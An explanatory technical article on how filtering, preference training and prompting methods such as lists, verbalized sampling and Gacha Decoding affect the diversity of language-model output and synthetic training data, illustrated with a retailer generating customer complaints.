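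*Beyond Model Collapse* (Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues, 2024) reached a much more favorable conclusion about filters. The researchers trained a network to calculate the eigenvalues of small matrices. Its first answer was within 1% of the correct one for 20.2% of matrices, but when they collected 50 candidate answers per matrix, at least one was that close for 60.4%. Selecting the candidate that the network rated most likely did not help, because that candidate was that close for only 19.2% of matrices. The output therefore contained useful data that an outside verifier could find.

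Their theory explains how good the verifier has to be. Let e be the generator's error rate, and suppose the verifier keeps a fraction φ of correct answers and ψ of wrong ones. Correct answers outnumber wrong ones in the filtered data if (1 − e)φ > eψ, which means that

e < φ / (φ + ψ)

With no filter, φ and ψ are both 1 and the limit is 50%. A verifier that keeps 90% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones raises the limit to 75%. Feng and colleagues proved that, for an idealized classifier with two categories and unlimited data, training succeeds completely below the limit and fails completely above it.

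They also tested verification on news summaries. They fine-tuned Llama 2 on an eighth of a dataset, had it summarize all the articles, and kept the eighth of its summaries that best matched the human ones. A model trained on these did better than one trained on every human summary in the dataset. This saved no human work, because the selection needed a human summary of every article. When Llama 2 chose the summaries it found most predictable, without using human ones, the results still improved on the generator, but letting the stronger Llama 3 choose was little better than choosing at random.

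These results are compatible with those of Qiao and colleagues, because the two teams filtered different things. Feng and colleagues took their matrices and news articles from outside the generator and filtered only the answers, so the generator did not have to produce varied questions. The retailer's generator has to invent the complaints. The theory also describes the verifier by how it treats correct answers on average, so a verifier with an excellent φ can still reject nearly every valid complaint of one rare kind.

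In *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained an image generator on 500 handwritten digits, then retrained it on its own output, keeping the 10% of images of each digit that a verifier rated most realistic. They filtered each digit separately because the ones that are easy to draw would otherwise have dominated. The images improved greatly, then stopped improving. The researchers attribute this partly to the small initial sample and partly to the verifier, which disproportionately rejected forms that were harder to generate, so filtering each digit separately did not protect the variety within it.

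Developers can also select for variety directly. *SPARQ* (2025) compared filters for generated reasoning problems. Filtering for quality alone gave better results on problems like those in the training data, while filtering for diversity gave better results on unfamiliar ones. A filter that combined the two did best at nearly every dataset size. A medical study, *AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability* (2026), kept the synthetic samples that most resembled real data and added real samples from the tails of the distribution.

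*NeMo Data Designer* recommends auditing rejected records as well as accepted ones. The retailer's engineer could calculate the acceptance rate for each of the 50 rare kinds of complaint that the staff listed and look for rates far below the average. But automatic labels may be least reliable for the rejected records. *Auditing Quality Filters for Long-Tail Human Data Curation* (2026) examined a filter for real images of people in a construction-robotics project. A check for noise undermined the simplest audit of the rejected images, and the finding that the filter selectively removed one group of poses relied on other measurements. Someone at the retailer should therefore read a sample of the rejected complaints before trusting the acceptance rates.

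## How preference training concentrates a model's output

Preference training changes the generator's probabilities, whereas sampling settings and filters act on the probabilities it already has. Preference training can therefore make a rare complaint rarer even at a temperature of 1 with no filter. One explanation is typicality bias, raters' tendency to prefer familiar text when answers are equally good. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) worked out in *Verbalized Sampling* how such a bias would narrow a model's output.

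### From a taste for the familiar to a narrow output

For a given prompt, let P₀(y) be the base model's probability of answer y. Zhang and colleagues assume that the reward for the answer is

r(y) = t(y) + α ln P₀(y)

Here t(y) is the answer's true quality and α is the strength of the typicality bias. The base model's probability stands in for familiarity, because the model learned it from a vast amount of text.

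RLHF looks for the probabilities P(y) that maximize

Σ_y P(y) r(y) − β KL(P‖P₀)

This objective is the average reward minus a penalty for moving away from the base model, and the KL coefficient β sets the size of the penalty. DPO optimizes the same objective without a separate reward model.

At the maximum, shifting a little probability from one answer to another cannot improve the total. That requires r(y) − β ln(P(y) / P₀(y)) to be the same for every answer, which gives

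P(y) ∝ P₀(y) × exp(r(y) / β)

The bias adds α ln P₀(y) to the reward, and exp(α ln P₀(y) / β) is simply P₀(y) to the power α/β. The result is therefore

P(y) ∝ P₀(y)^γ × exp(t(y) / β), where γ = 1 + α/β

Any positive α makes the sharpening exponent γ greater than 1. The quality term is the same for equally good answers and cancels out, so only the base model's probabilities determine which of them the trained model favors.

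Suppose the retailer's generator can write four equally good complaints, and the base model gives them probabilities of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%. If α is 0.2 and β is 0.1, γ is 3. Cubing the four probabilities and rescaling them gives 64%, 27%, 8% and 1%. In 10,000 complaints, the rarest one appears about 100 times instead of 1,000, although no rater thought it worse than the others.

A γ of 3 has the same effect on these four answers as a temperature of one third. The engineer could try to undo it by raising the temperature to 3, but that would also weaken the quality term, which keeps bad answers rare.

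### How strong the bias is

To estimate α, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a public dataset in which people rated answers separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They took 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings and checked whether raters found the more typical answer more helpful. α was 0.57 with Llama 3.1 405B as the base model and 0.65 with GLM 4.5, with a standard error of about 0.07 in both cases. When an answer's typicality relative to the other answer in its pair rose from one standard deviation below average to one above, its chance of being rated more helpful rose by 17 to 19 percentage points.

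The researchers also tested four other preference datasets with five smaller base models. The base models assigned the preferred answer a higher probability in 54% to 62% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected by chance. GPT-4 supplied the ratings in one of these datasets, so the bias also appears in ratings made by a model.

Equally correct answers can still differ in quality. A clearly written answer may be both more helpful and easier to predict. If so, some of α reflects a sensible preference for clear writing.

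The estimates also can't be used directly in the formula for γ. Zhang and colleagues fitted α to the average log-probability per token, but the derivation uses the log-probability of the whole answer, which is 200 times as large for a 200-token answer. With β at 0.1, an α of 0.57 would give a γ of 6.7, but correcting for length reduces it to about 1.03 for 200-token answers. The data are good evidence that the bias exists, but they don't show that it is strong enough to cause most of the narrowing.

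### Concentration without typicality bias

If α is 0, equally good answers keep the base model's proportions. But a reward model rarely gives two answers exactly the same score. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) points out that even a small difference in reward can produce a large difference in probability. If one answer scores higher by Δ, training multiplies its odds against the other by exp(Δ/β). For a Δ of 0.01, that factor is 1.1 when β is 0.1, but about 22,000 when β is 0.001. When β is very small, the correct solution to the training objective can therefore be a model that gives nearly all its probability to one answer.

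*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the collapse to maximizing the average reward, and treats the KL penalty as only opposing it. In both accounts, a weak penalty allows more concentration. Neither requires the favored answer to be a familiar one, since a quirk of the reward model could just as well favor an unusual one.

*What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer, 2026) directly tested the effect of the KL penalty. The researchers trained models to favor one side of questions about cultural values, such as whether to put the individual or the group first. The models soon chose that side on nearly every new question. They also became worse at arguing the other side when prompted to, and the loss was greater when the penalty was weaker. In most failures, the model could no longer identify which of two answers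 expressed the requested view. The training was deliberately one-sided, so the effect may be smaller in commercial models. Still, the result suggests that a developer cannot always recover a suppressed viewpoint by prompting for it.

### Where in training the variety disappears

In a test by Zhang and colleagues, Tulu 3 70B lost more diversity during instruction tuning than during preference training, which suggests that preference training was not the main cause of this model's loss. The developers of Tulu 3, an open model, published a version from each training stage. Zhang and colleagues had each version continue poems and scored diversity as 100% minus the average similarity of the results. The base model scored 45.4%. With a plain request for one poem at a time, the score was 20.8% after instruction tuning and 10.8% after preference training with DPO.

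The model lost 24.6 of the 34.6 points before preference training began, so typicality bias in preference data can't explain that part of the drop. DPO then roughly halved the variety that was left.

In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) followed three versions of OLMo 3 7B through training. They gave each version 15 tasks, from summarizing news to writing stories, and measured how much its 16 answers to each prompt differed in meaning. The table shows the percentage of the base model's diversity that remained.

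| Version of OLMo 3 | After instruction tuning | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think | 38% | 34% | 38% |
| Instruct | 62% | 39% | 34% |
| RL-Zero | not used | not used | 93% |

Think was trained on 2.3 million reasoning examples written by two models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, and lost most of its variety at that stage. Instruct started from the tuned Think model and recovered some variety when trained on a broader mixture of sources, but DPO removed it again. This suggests that the training data matter as much as the method, although Instruct's start from Think complicates the comparison. RL-Zero skipped supervised fine-tuning and DPO and kept nearly all its variety, but its variants solved only 50% to 61% of a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 93% for Think.

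Some of the lost variety consisted of wrong answers. When Karouzos and colleagues counted only correct ones, less than 10% of the narrowing remained on one programming test, but 83% remained on a test of following instructions. The trade-off between quality and variety was clearest in stories. Another model rated the final Think and Instruct versions' stories better than the base model's in more than 97% of comparisons, but their stories were 63% less varied in meaning. Counting different word sequences would not have revealed this loss, because Think's score on such a measure rose from 0.23 to 0.80.

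### What instruction tuning adds

Instruction tuning might create these favorites or bring out ones that the base model already had. Fortier, Chen and West (2026) argue in *Is Convergence Inevitable?* that the base model already had them. When they asked the base version of Llama 3.1 8B to complete "Time is", the metaphors ranged from a rubber band to a worm. When they put "Sure! Happy to help." in front of the request, 87% of its metaphors compared time to a river. Two other base models compared time to a thief in 85% and 76% of cases. None of these models had received instruction tuning or preference training from its developer, though their training text may have included chatbot conversations.

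The researchers then ran their own instruction tuning on about 1,000 examples. Adding one copy of a metaphor that the model already favored raised that metaphor's share to between 48% and 92%, depending on the topic. Adding one copy of an odd metaphor, such as time as a sandwich, had no effect, but the model learned an odd metaphor from five to seven copies. Instruction tuning can therefore introduce a new habit, although it strengthens an old one far more easily. The experiment used one small model and five topics, and commercial instruction datasets are much larger.

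Chat models receive each request inside a template that marks where the user's turn ends and the model's begins, and this template also affects how varied their output is. In *The Price of Format*, Yun, An and colleagues (2025) gave five tuned models the same requests with and without the template. Removing it increased diversity in 41 of 45 comparisons. For Llama 3 8B, the average distance between endings to the same short story doubled, from 0.19 to 0.38.

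Part of that gain may be worthless, because a tuned model is less likely to follow the request when the template's markers are missing. In a model that Yun and colleagues tuned themselves, accuracy on school mathematics fell from 39% to 24% without the template. Keeping the template and telling a model to be creative usually recovered less variety than removing the template.

### Tracing the lighthouse stories

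Because OLMo 3's developer publishes the training data, researchers can also look for the source of one habit, which is rarely possible. Hamilton and Mimno searched the post-training data for stories containing any of the 11 words that dominate model-written fiction, such as "Elias" and "lighthouse".

| Stage of training | Stories | Stories with any of the words | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction tuning | 68,674 | 2,092 | 3.0% |
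| DPO | 6,876 | 548 | 8.0% |
| Reinforcement learning | 3,408 | 370 | 10.9% |

The words are more frequent in the later stages, and in a few small datasets they appear in more than a fifth of the stories. Hamilton and Mimno infer that small datasets, combined with powerful preference training, can have an outsized influence on what a model writes. They speculate that the lighthouse keeper remains a safe choice because developers train models to avoid copyrighted characters and adult content, which fill many of the other stories.

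The inference is plausible but weak. Most of these stories are in the instruction-tuning data, not the preference data. DPO learns from the contrast between a preferred answer and a rejected one, but Hamilton and Mimno counted only the preferred answers. If lighthouses are just as common in the rejected answers, there is no obvious reason for DPO to make them more likely. Hamilton and Mimno also did not retrain the model without the roughly 3,000 stories, which would be the most direct test.

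The base model might already favor lighthouses when it is prompted as an assistant to write a story. The word is rare in the pre-training data, but a model's probabilities depend on the prompt. In Fortier and colleagues' experiment, one base model prompted as an assistant compared hope to a lighthouse 34% of the time. A lighthouse is a natural image for hope, so this is weak evidence about stories, but anyone could test the idea by prompting OLMo 3's base model for stories in the same way.

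Training on other models' output could explain why models from several companies share the habit. If QwQ or DeepSeek-R1 favored Elias and his lighthouse, the Think version of OLMo 3 could have learned the habit from their 2.3 million examples in its training data. The Instruct version also learned from text by OpenAI's models. The habit could spread this way even if every developer chose its human raters carefully, and later models could learn it in turn from each new model's output. The evidence for this is mixed, since the share of stories with the telltale words ranges from 1.8% to 22.8% across datasets whose names refer to DeepSeek-R1. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not publish their training data, so outsiders can't trace the habit through their models.

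### Changes to training that restore variety

The simplest change is to train on better examples. Karouzos and colleagues advise developers who want variety not to train on the output of only one or two models. But in *LLMs and the Homogenization of Teaching* (2026), training on teachers' writing generally brought limited gains. A model tuned on their essay feedback did use more kinds of comment, but it overshot, criticizing in 29% of comments compared with the teachers' 19%, and it used a smaller vocabulary for each kind.

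Developers can also leave out the chat template during instruction tuning. Yun and colleagues trained a small Llama model this way, and its output was more varied than the usual version's on most tasks. It scored higher in mathematics (44% against 39%) but lower in programming (13% against 16%). Mixing plain text into the usual training data helped little.

Diversity-aware preference optimization changes what the training rewards. GX-Chen and colleagues' method, mode anchored reward augmentation, gives a bonus to good answers that the base model rarely produces. If a good answer has probability P₀(y) and a common good answer z has probability P₀(z), the adjusted reward is

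r′(y) = r(z) + β ln(P₀(z) / P₀(y))

In the example of four complaints, the one at 10% gets a bonus of β ln 4, which multiplies its weight by four to match the one at 40%. All four end up at 25%. The researchers report more variety with no loss of quality, both in language models and in a model that designs molecules. However, the retailer doesn't need equal shares, because complaints about ferries really are rarer than complaints about late parcels. The method also can't reward a complaint that the model never writes during training.

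Dierking and colleagues' stance-distribution matching lets the developer choose the proportions of viewpoints in a model's answers. A second language model labels the viewpoint of each answer, and training raises the reward while keeping the mix close to the developer's target. In their experiments, this improved the reward on one set of values and moved the mix of viewpoints on another set closer to its target. The retailer could set the target from its real mail, but it would need to know the kinds of complaint in advance and have a model that labels them reliably.

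A developer who has both the base model and the tuned one can avoid retraining. A language model processes text through a stack of layers. In *Not All Layers Need Tuning*, Zhang, Wang and Soh (2026) replaced a run of consecutive layers in the tuned model with the matching layers from the base model. To choose the run, they asked the models for random numbers and letters within a given range, because it is easy to check whether such answers are valid and how evenly they are spread. They picked the run that gave the most even spread while keeping validity to at least 90% of the tuned model's level. In Llama 3.1 8B, this meant restoring six layers near the middle.

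Across three models, diversity in poems, stories and jokes rose by an average of 42.5%, while quality, as scored by another model, fell by 2.1%. On questions with many right answers, such as naming a national park, coverage rose by 169.5% and precision fell by 1.8%. Restoring the same number of layers at the start of the model had little effect, and restoring them at the end could damage the answers. Averaging the weights of the two models, a simpler alternative, raised diversity in creative writing by only 27.3% and lowered quality by 6.0%.

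The search for the best layers took between 30 minutes and an hour on one GPU, whereas the researchers estimated that retraining a model of this size for diversity would take about three days. The altered model needs no more computation to run. But they tested only models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and the method requires the weights of both versions, so the retailer couldn't use it on a model it can reach only through a company's programming interface. Restored layers also bring back only what the base model learned, including any imbalance in its training text.

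## Asking repeatedly, asking for lists and asking for probabilities

An engineer who can reach the generator only through a company's programming interface can't retrain it, but can still change the prompt. The simplest changes supply no new facts. They only alter how many answers the prompt requests and in what form. Zhang and colleagues, who derived the effect of typicality bias, give these versions for one task, writing jokes about coffee:

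| Method | Prompt |
|---|---|
| Separate requests | "Tell a joke about coffee", in a new conversation each time |
| List | "Tell 5 jokes about coffee" |
| Conversation | "Tell a joke about coffee", then "Tell another joke about coffee" |
| Verbalized sampling | "Tell 5 jokes with their probabilities" |
| Verbalized sampling over several turns | The same, then "Tell 5 more with probabilities" |

The full prompt for verbalized sampling also tells the model to sample its answers at random. The user can ask for samples from the full distribution or only from its tails, where each answer should have a probability below 0.10.

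### What each request makes the model do

Separate requests all start from the same prompt, and none includes the output of the others. If the retailer's generator writes about late parcels 90% of the time, there is a 59% chance that five requests will all produce complaints about late parcels.

In a list, the model writes each complaint with the earlier ones in front of it. For answers y₁, y₂ and y₃ to a request x, the probabilities are

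separate requests: P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x) × P(y₃ | x)

list: P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × P(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂)

Lists in ordinary text rarely repeat an item, so once a list contains y₁, a model trained on such text gives a second copy of it a low probability. Asking for another answer in the same conversation discourages repeats in the same way, but needs a separate call for each answer.

Zhang and colleagues explain the difference by imagining a model so collapsed that it always gives its most likely response. It tells the same joke every time it is asked for one. If it is asked for five, it gives five different jokes, but repeating the request produces the same list. If it is asked for jokes with probabilities, its most likely response is a description of a distribution, which they argue can approximate the one the model learned in pre-training. The argument assumes that a model can describe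 that distribution accurately.

Longer lists bring more variety but worse answers. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *No Single Best Model for Diversity*, collected 50 answers per question from 18 open-weight models, using prompts that asked for one answer, two answers or all possible answers. For a model picked at random, the 50 answers included about 14 different ones with the first prompt, 18 with the second and 28 with the third. Average quality, on a scale from 1 to 10, fell from 4.9 to 4.5 and then 3.7, and later items in a list were worse than earlier ones. When asked for all possible answers, most models gave only 4 to 14 per call, so even this prompt had to be repeated to reach 50.

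### Lists as training data

Asking for several examples in one request can also improve a student model. In El-Hajjami and Salinesi (2025), *Multi-Sample Prompting and Actor-Critic Prompt Optimization for Diverse Synthetic Data Generation*, GPT-4.1 nano wrote software requirements, which are statements of what a program must do. One set of prompts asked for a single requirement and the other for 20. Both specified the same mix of industries, sources and formats. The researchers trained classifiers on 500 examples per category and tested them on real requirements. The table gives F1 scores in percent, which combine the share of a classifier's labels that are correct with the share of each category's cases that it finds.

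| Task | One per request | 20 per request | Real training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security or not | 32.5 | 76.3 | 68.5 |
| Quality or not | 43.0 | 59.0 | 68.8 |
| Functional or not | 36.5 | 42.5 | 84.5 |
| Type of defect | 41.4 | 52.6 | 37.2 |

Asking for 20 examples at a time raised the score by 6 to 43.8 points. Their average similarity fell by 22% to 28%, and the number of calls fell by a factor of 20.

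The largest gain started from a very low base. If the test set has the same mix as the full dataset, a program that labels every requirement "not security" would score about 49%, well above the 32.5% for single requests. On the functional task, even the improved classifier scored less than the 47% that labelling everything "functional" would score. The two wins over real data are also less impressive than they look, because the real defects dataset has only 131 examples, 30% of which went into the test set, while the synthetic one has 3,000.

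El-Hajjami and Salinesi then had a program rewrite the 20-example prompts to increase the average distance between examples. The score rose by 32.5 points on the functional task but fell by 4.5 on security and 7.8 on defects. Average similarity hardly changed on any of the three tasks, so it can't explain the gain or the losses.

### What verbalized sampling achieved

Zhang and colleagues tested verbalized sampling on ten models, including GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet. The models continued poems, wrote stories and told jokes, producing 30 responses to each of 100 prompts per task. With verbalized sampling, diversity (again 100% minus average similarity) was 1.6 to 2.1 times as high as with separate requests. Larger models gained 1.5 to 2 times as much diversity as smaller ones. Quality fell somewhat with lists and with the basic form of verbalized sampling, but less in the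 larger models.

Verbalized sampling also recovered much of the variety that training had suppressed in Tulu 3 70B. The diversity of the model's poems was 45.4% in the base model and 10.8% after preference training, and prompting with verbalized sampling raised it to about 30%.

In another test, the researchers asked for names of US states. Separate requests mostly produced a few states, such as California and Texas. For verbalized sampling, they averaged the probabilities that Claude 4 Sonnet stated in ten trials and compared them with how often each state's name occurs in RedPajama, a public pre-training dataset. The two distributions were fairly close, with a KL divergence of 0.12. But large errors in rare items can occur even when the divergence is this small, as in the earlier example of 100 rare kinds of complaint. The frequency of names on the web may also differ from the distribution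 a developer wants. For example, the retailer's mail may contain far more complaints from Ohio than web text would suggest.

The test most relevant to synthetic data was in mathematics. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each wrote 1,000 competition questions per method, and Qwen3-32B supplied the solutions. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned three small Qwen models on each dataset and tested them on three mathematics benchmarks.

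| Source of the questions | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 32.8% |
| Separate requests | 30.6% |
| Conversation | 33.2% |
| Separate requests, with step-by-step thinking | 33.7% |
| List of five | 34.3% |
| Verbalized sampling | 36.1% |
| Verbalized sampling, with step-by-step thinking | 36.9% |
| Verbalized sampling over several turns | 37.5% |

Training on questions from separate requests lowered the models' average accuracy, mostly because Qwen3-4B, the most accurate model beforehand, lost several points. The basic form of verbalized sampling beat lists for all six combinations of generator and student. Its average lead was 2.7 points when GPT-4.1 wrote the questions, but only 0.8 when Gemini did. The accuracies alone don't show that variety caused these gains, since a different prompt may also produce harder or clearer questions.

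### Whether the list or the probabilities do the work

A verbalized sampling prompt asks for a list, asks for a number beside each item, and tells the model to sample at random. Zhang and colleagues' human ratings help to separate the effect of asking for a list from the effects of the other two instructions. People rated how much pairs of outputs differed, from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar).

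| Task | Separate requests | List | Verbalized sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

For jokes, the list alone brought 93% of the improvement. For poems it brought about a third, and for stories almost none.

Liu and colleagues made a closer comparison by adding probabilities to a request for all possible answers and changing little else. They put the request either in the user's message or in a system message, a standing instruction that comes before it. The system message followed Zhang and colleagues' format but asked for all answers instead of five. For questions with a fixed set of answers, such as the days of the week, the scores below give coverage after 50 answers. For open-ended questions, they give the total quality of the different answers among 200, as a percentage of the maximum possible.

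| Prompt and model | Fixed answers: all | Fixed answers: all, with probabilities | Open-ended: all | Open-ended: all, with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User message, Llama 3.1 8B | 88.6% | 89.8% | 26.1% | 23.8% |
| User message, GPT-4o | 89.8% | 84.3% | 24.8% | 19.6% |
| System message, Llama 3.1 8B | 72.0% | 79.2% | 24.6% | 25.5% |
| System message, GPT-4o | 68.1% | 68.6% | 16.9% | 17.5% |

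Asking for probabilities in the system message helped every time, which agrees with Zhang and colleagues. But the plain user message did better than that format in every column, and adding probabilities to the user message helped in only one case out of four. Two fairly old models are a narrow basis for a general rule, but the results suggest that the wording and position of the request matter at least as much as the probabilities.

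Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Gacha Decoding*, ran a larger comparison that also favored lists on most tasks. They tried lists of 8 to 256 items and settled on 32 for chat requests and image descriptions and 8 for stories. They collected up to 512 responses per prompt and measured variety only among those that passed a quality check. For all four main models, lists did better than verbalized sampling on chat requests and image descriptions but worse on stories.

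The story result may have little to do with probabilities. The prompt for verbalized sampling asked for about 400 words per story, because the models otherwise wrote one-sentence snippets, but the list prompt set no length. With Claude Opus 4.8, only 19% of the stories from lists passed the quality check, compared with 47% from verbalized sampling. Before the check, the stories from lists were more varied than those from verbalized sampling.

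The two prompts also had different aims, since the list prompt asked for "meaningfully distinct" responses and the other asked for a random sample from the full distribution. A faithful random sample of complaints would contain many about late parcels, so a lower diversity score isn't necessarily a failure. On current evidence, asking for a list accounts for much of the gain in variety, and asking for probabilities sometimes adds to it. Nobody has yet shown that the stated probabilities would match the proportions in real data such as a retailer's mail.

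### Repetition across hundreds of requests

Asking for a list prevents repetition only within a single call. Lingo and Chhajer (2026), in *Dynamic Context Evolution for Scalable Synthetic Data Generation*, had GPT-5 mini write 200 batches of five ideas without showing it earlier batches. They measured the share of ideas in the last 50 batches that had a cosine similarity above 0.85 to an idea in the first 50 batches. It was 4% for sustainable packaging, 8.4% for creative writing prompts and 34% for exam questions in introductory biology and computer science.

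The model doesn't change between batches, although the study calls the pattern a progressive loss of diversity. Every call starts from the same prompt, so batch 200 comes from the same distribution as batch 1. Repeats become more common because each new idea has more earlier ones to match. If a generator picked at random from 1,000 equally likely exam questions, a new question would have a 5% chance of repeating an earlier one after 50 questions and a 39% chance after 500. Exam questions written by hundreds of teachers would overlap too, and the study has no human sample for comparison.

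Dynamic Context Evolution, their remedy, gives the process a memory. It has three parts:

- The model estimates how likely another model would be to produce each idea, and a filter discards ideas rated 0.10 or higher.
- A database stores an embedding of every accepted idea, and the program rejects a new idea whose similarity to any stored one exceeds 0.85.
- The program rewrites the prompt for each batch. It lists the ten latest ideas and five from crowded areas as things to avoid, and shows how many ideas each category has.

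The rewritten prompt also includes one of four instructions, used in rotation: fill the emptiest categories, reverse an assumption behind recent ideas, borrow from another industry, or work under an extreme constraint. One prompt asked how someone from aerospace engineering or marine biology would design packaging. Generating 1,000 candidates this way cost about $0.50.

The full method reduced the repetition rate to zero in all three subjects. The database alone did the same in the packaging test, as expected, because it rejects ideas by the same measure and threshold that define repetition. The share of ideas it rejects is more informative. With only the first two parts of the method, the database rejected 30.1% of Claude Haiku 4.5's packaging ideas. When the program also rewrote the prompts, the database rejected 11.0%, so the new prompts steered the model away from old ideas. For GPT-5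 mini, the rejection rate fell only from 5.7% to 5.0%.

The filter based on stated probabilities had almost no effect at its standard setting. Without an instruction to be unusual, the model rated 852 of 1,000 ideas at 0.10 or higher. When the prompt asked for ideas below 0.10, the model rated nearly every idea below that threshold, and the database accounted for practically all the rejections. The ideas may have become more unusual, or the model may only have written smaller numbers. Among the ideas generated without the instruction, the ratings were almost unrelated to an idea's distance from the average one, with a correlation of −0.065.

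Lingo and Chhajer's classifier tests don't show whether the method helps with real data. They tested each classifier on a held-out part of the same synthetic dataset that trained it, using categories that the generator had named. The F1 score was higher with the full method than without it for packaging (30.5% versus 15.2%), but lower for exam questions (1.2% versus 33.2%). Many exam categories had too few examples to use, and loosening the similarity threshold to 0.90 raised the 1.2% score to 44.9%.

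A memory would help the retailer find rare kinds of complaint but would under-represent the common ones. Real customers send thousands of nearly identical messages about late parcels, and the database would reject most such messages. The engineer could use the memory to list the kinds of complaint, then decide separately how many of each to generate.

### Choosing with dice

Gacha Decoding replaces memory with random choices made outside the model. Its name comes from Japanese vending machines that dispense a random toy. For one response to a chat request, the method works as follows:

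1. The model names four decisions that would shape the response, without making them.
2. For the first decision, the model lists at least 24 options, and a random number generator picks one, giving each the same chance.
3. The model lists options for the next decision that fit the choices so far, the generator picks again, and so on.
4. The model proposes eight overall approaches, and the generator picks one.
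5. In a new conversation, the model writes a response that follows all the choices.

For a complaint, the first decision might be what went wrong. If the option drawn is a parcel left with a neighbor, the options for the next decision could include that the neighbor has moved away, a detail unlikely to appear in a list of complete complaints.

The table shows Vendi scores for 256 responses per prompt from Claude Opus 4.8, counting only responses that reached at least 95% of the average quality of responses from separate requests. The chat requests come from the "Artificial Hivemind" study's collection.

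| Method | Chat | Stories | Images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate requests | 1.8 | 5.5 | 3.0 |
| Random string in the prompt | 2.9 | 6.1 | 4.1 |
| Verbalized sampling | 4.1 | 6.9 | 3.6 |
| Persona prompt | 5.5 | 8.4 | 4.6 |
| List | 7.9 | 5.7 | 6.8 |
| Gacha Decoding | 13.1 | 11.8 | 10.0 |

Gacha Decoding also came first for the other three main models on all three tasks. These results depend on the random number generator. When Geng and colleagues let Opus 4.8 choose from its own options instead, the score for 128 chat responses fell from 10.6 to 5.3, because the model tended to pick options near the middle of the list.

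They also tried always taking the most likely token, which removes the randomness inside the model. For GPT-OSS 120B, an open-weight OpenAI model, the chat score with Gacha Decoding barely moved, from 10.1 to 9.6, while the score with lists fell from 7.6 to 4.7. This is what one would expect from Zhang and colleagues' imaginary collapsed model, since a list still varies within a call but further calls add little. Across five Qwen 3.5 models, those with higher scores on an instruction-following test produced more variety with Gacha Decoding but tended to produce less across separate chat responses.

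With Gacha Decoding, about 20% of Opus 4.8's chat responses failed the quality check, compared with 5% for separate requests, so a developer would need to filter them before training. The method also takes many more calls than asking for lists. Geng and colleagues report that about 55 of its chat responses were as varied as 256 from lists. Gacha Decoding uses seven calls per response, so those 55 take about 385 calls, while lists of 32 provide 256 responses in eight calls. The list calls are longer, so the difference in cost is probably smaller. The researchers did not train any student models on the results.

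Drawing each problem with equal probability also gives the retailer the wrong proportions. If the generator lists 24 things that can go wrong with an order, late parcels and singed parcels each make up about 4% of the complaints, whatever their real shares. But because a separate program draws the problems, the engineer can replace the equal probabilities with shares counted from real mail.

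## Prompts that carry attributes, personas or examples

A developer can also settle part of each text before the generator starts writing. The prompt then carries a condition, such as a topic and a tone, a description of a customer, or a few real complaints to imitate. Each text comes from two draws: a program picks condition c with probability π(c), and the generator writes text y to fit it. Over the whole dataset, the probability of a text is

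P(y) = Σ_c π(c) × P(y | c)

Variety can disappear at either draw. If no condition on the list mentions deaf customers, the generator may never write about one. If it writes the same thing for many conditions, a longer list hardly helps. Effective numbers make the limit explicit:

texts overall ≤ conditions × texts per condition

The two sides are equal only if no two conditions ever lead to the same text.

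Suppose the engineer combines ten occupations with five moods to make 50 customer descriptions, and requests 200 complaints for each. For 30 of the descriptions, the generator writes nearly the same complaint about a late parcel. For each of the other 20, it writes versions of a different story. The 50 descriptions are equally common in the prompts, but the 10,000 texts contain 6,000 versions of one story and 200 of each of the others, so the effective number of stories is 6.5. If the engineer doubles the list of occupations and the generator treats the new ones the same way, the effective number rises only to 8.6.

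### Attributed prompts

Yu, Zhuang and colleagues (2023) introduced attributed prompting in *Large Language Model as Attributed Training Data Generator*. Their plain prompt was a request to ChatGPT for a New York Times article on a given topic. The attributed prompt also specified a subtopic, a length, a style (such as an opinion piece) and a continent. The researchers chose the attributes and their values from ChatGPT's suggestions. They removed values that fitted two topics, such as a subtopic on trade tariffs, which could belong under the economy or international business. For each prompt, a program then picked one of the topic's 600 combinations of values at random.

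The researchers did the same for product reviews, Reddit posts and technical questions. They trained a classifier on each dataset, using as many generated examples as there were real ones, and tested it on real texts.

| Training data | News | Amazon reviews | Reddit | StackExchange |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 75.5% | 57.3% | 53.5% | 42.9% |
| Attributed prompt | 81.3% | 66.1% | 63.3% | 49.0% |
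| Real texts | 83.8% | 82.2% | 84.2% | 67.6% |

Adding attributes to the prompt closed 70% of the gap to real data for news, but only 25% to 35% for the other three collections. Raising the temperature with the plain prompt gave no significant improvement.

Variety itself seems to have helped. Accuracy usually fell when Yu and colleagues fixed one attribute at a single value. When they combined the best single value of every attribute into one prompt, it did significantly worse than random combinations of values.

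The articles generated with attributes still lacked much of the variety of real ones. The real news articles contained 70,800 different words, compared with 20,600 for the plain prompt and 21,400 for the attributed one. Adding attributes lowered the average similarity within a topic from 0.57 to 0.47, compared with 0.36 for real articles. But it raised the average similarity across the whole news dataset from 0.135 to 0.182, perhaps because articles on different topics now shared the same few continents and styles.

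In the paper's examples of articles on the federal budget, the plain prompt produced three stories about the US government's budget, and the attributed prompt produced stories about Germany, Mexico and Japan. The two real articles were both American, but one was about Detroit's creditors and the other about the Postal Service's debts. The comparison suggests that the generated articles lacked specific events like these. The attributes changed the country, but the generator still had to supply the events.

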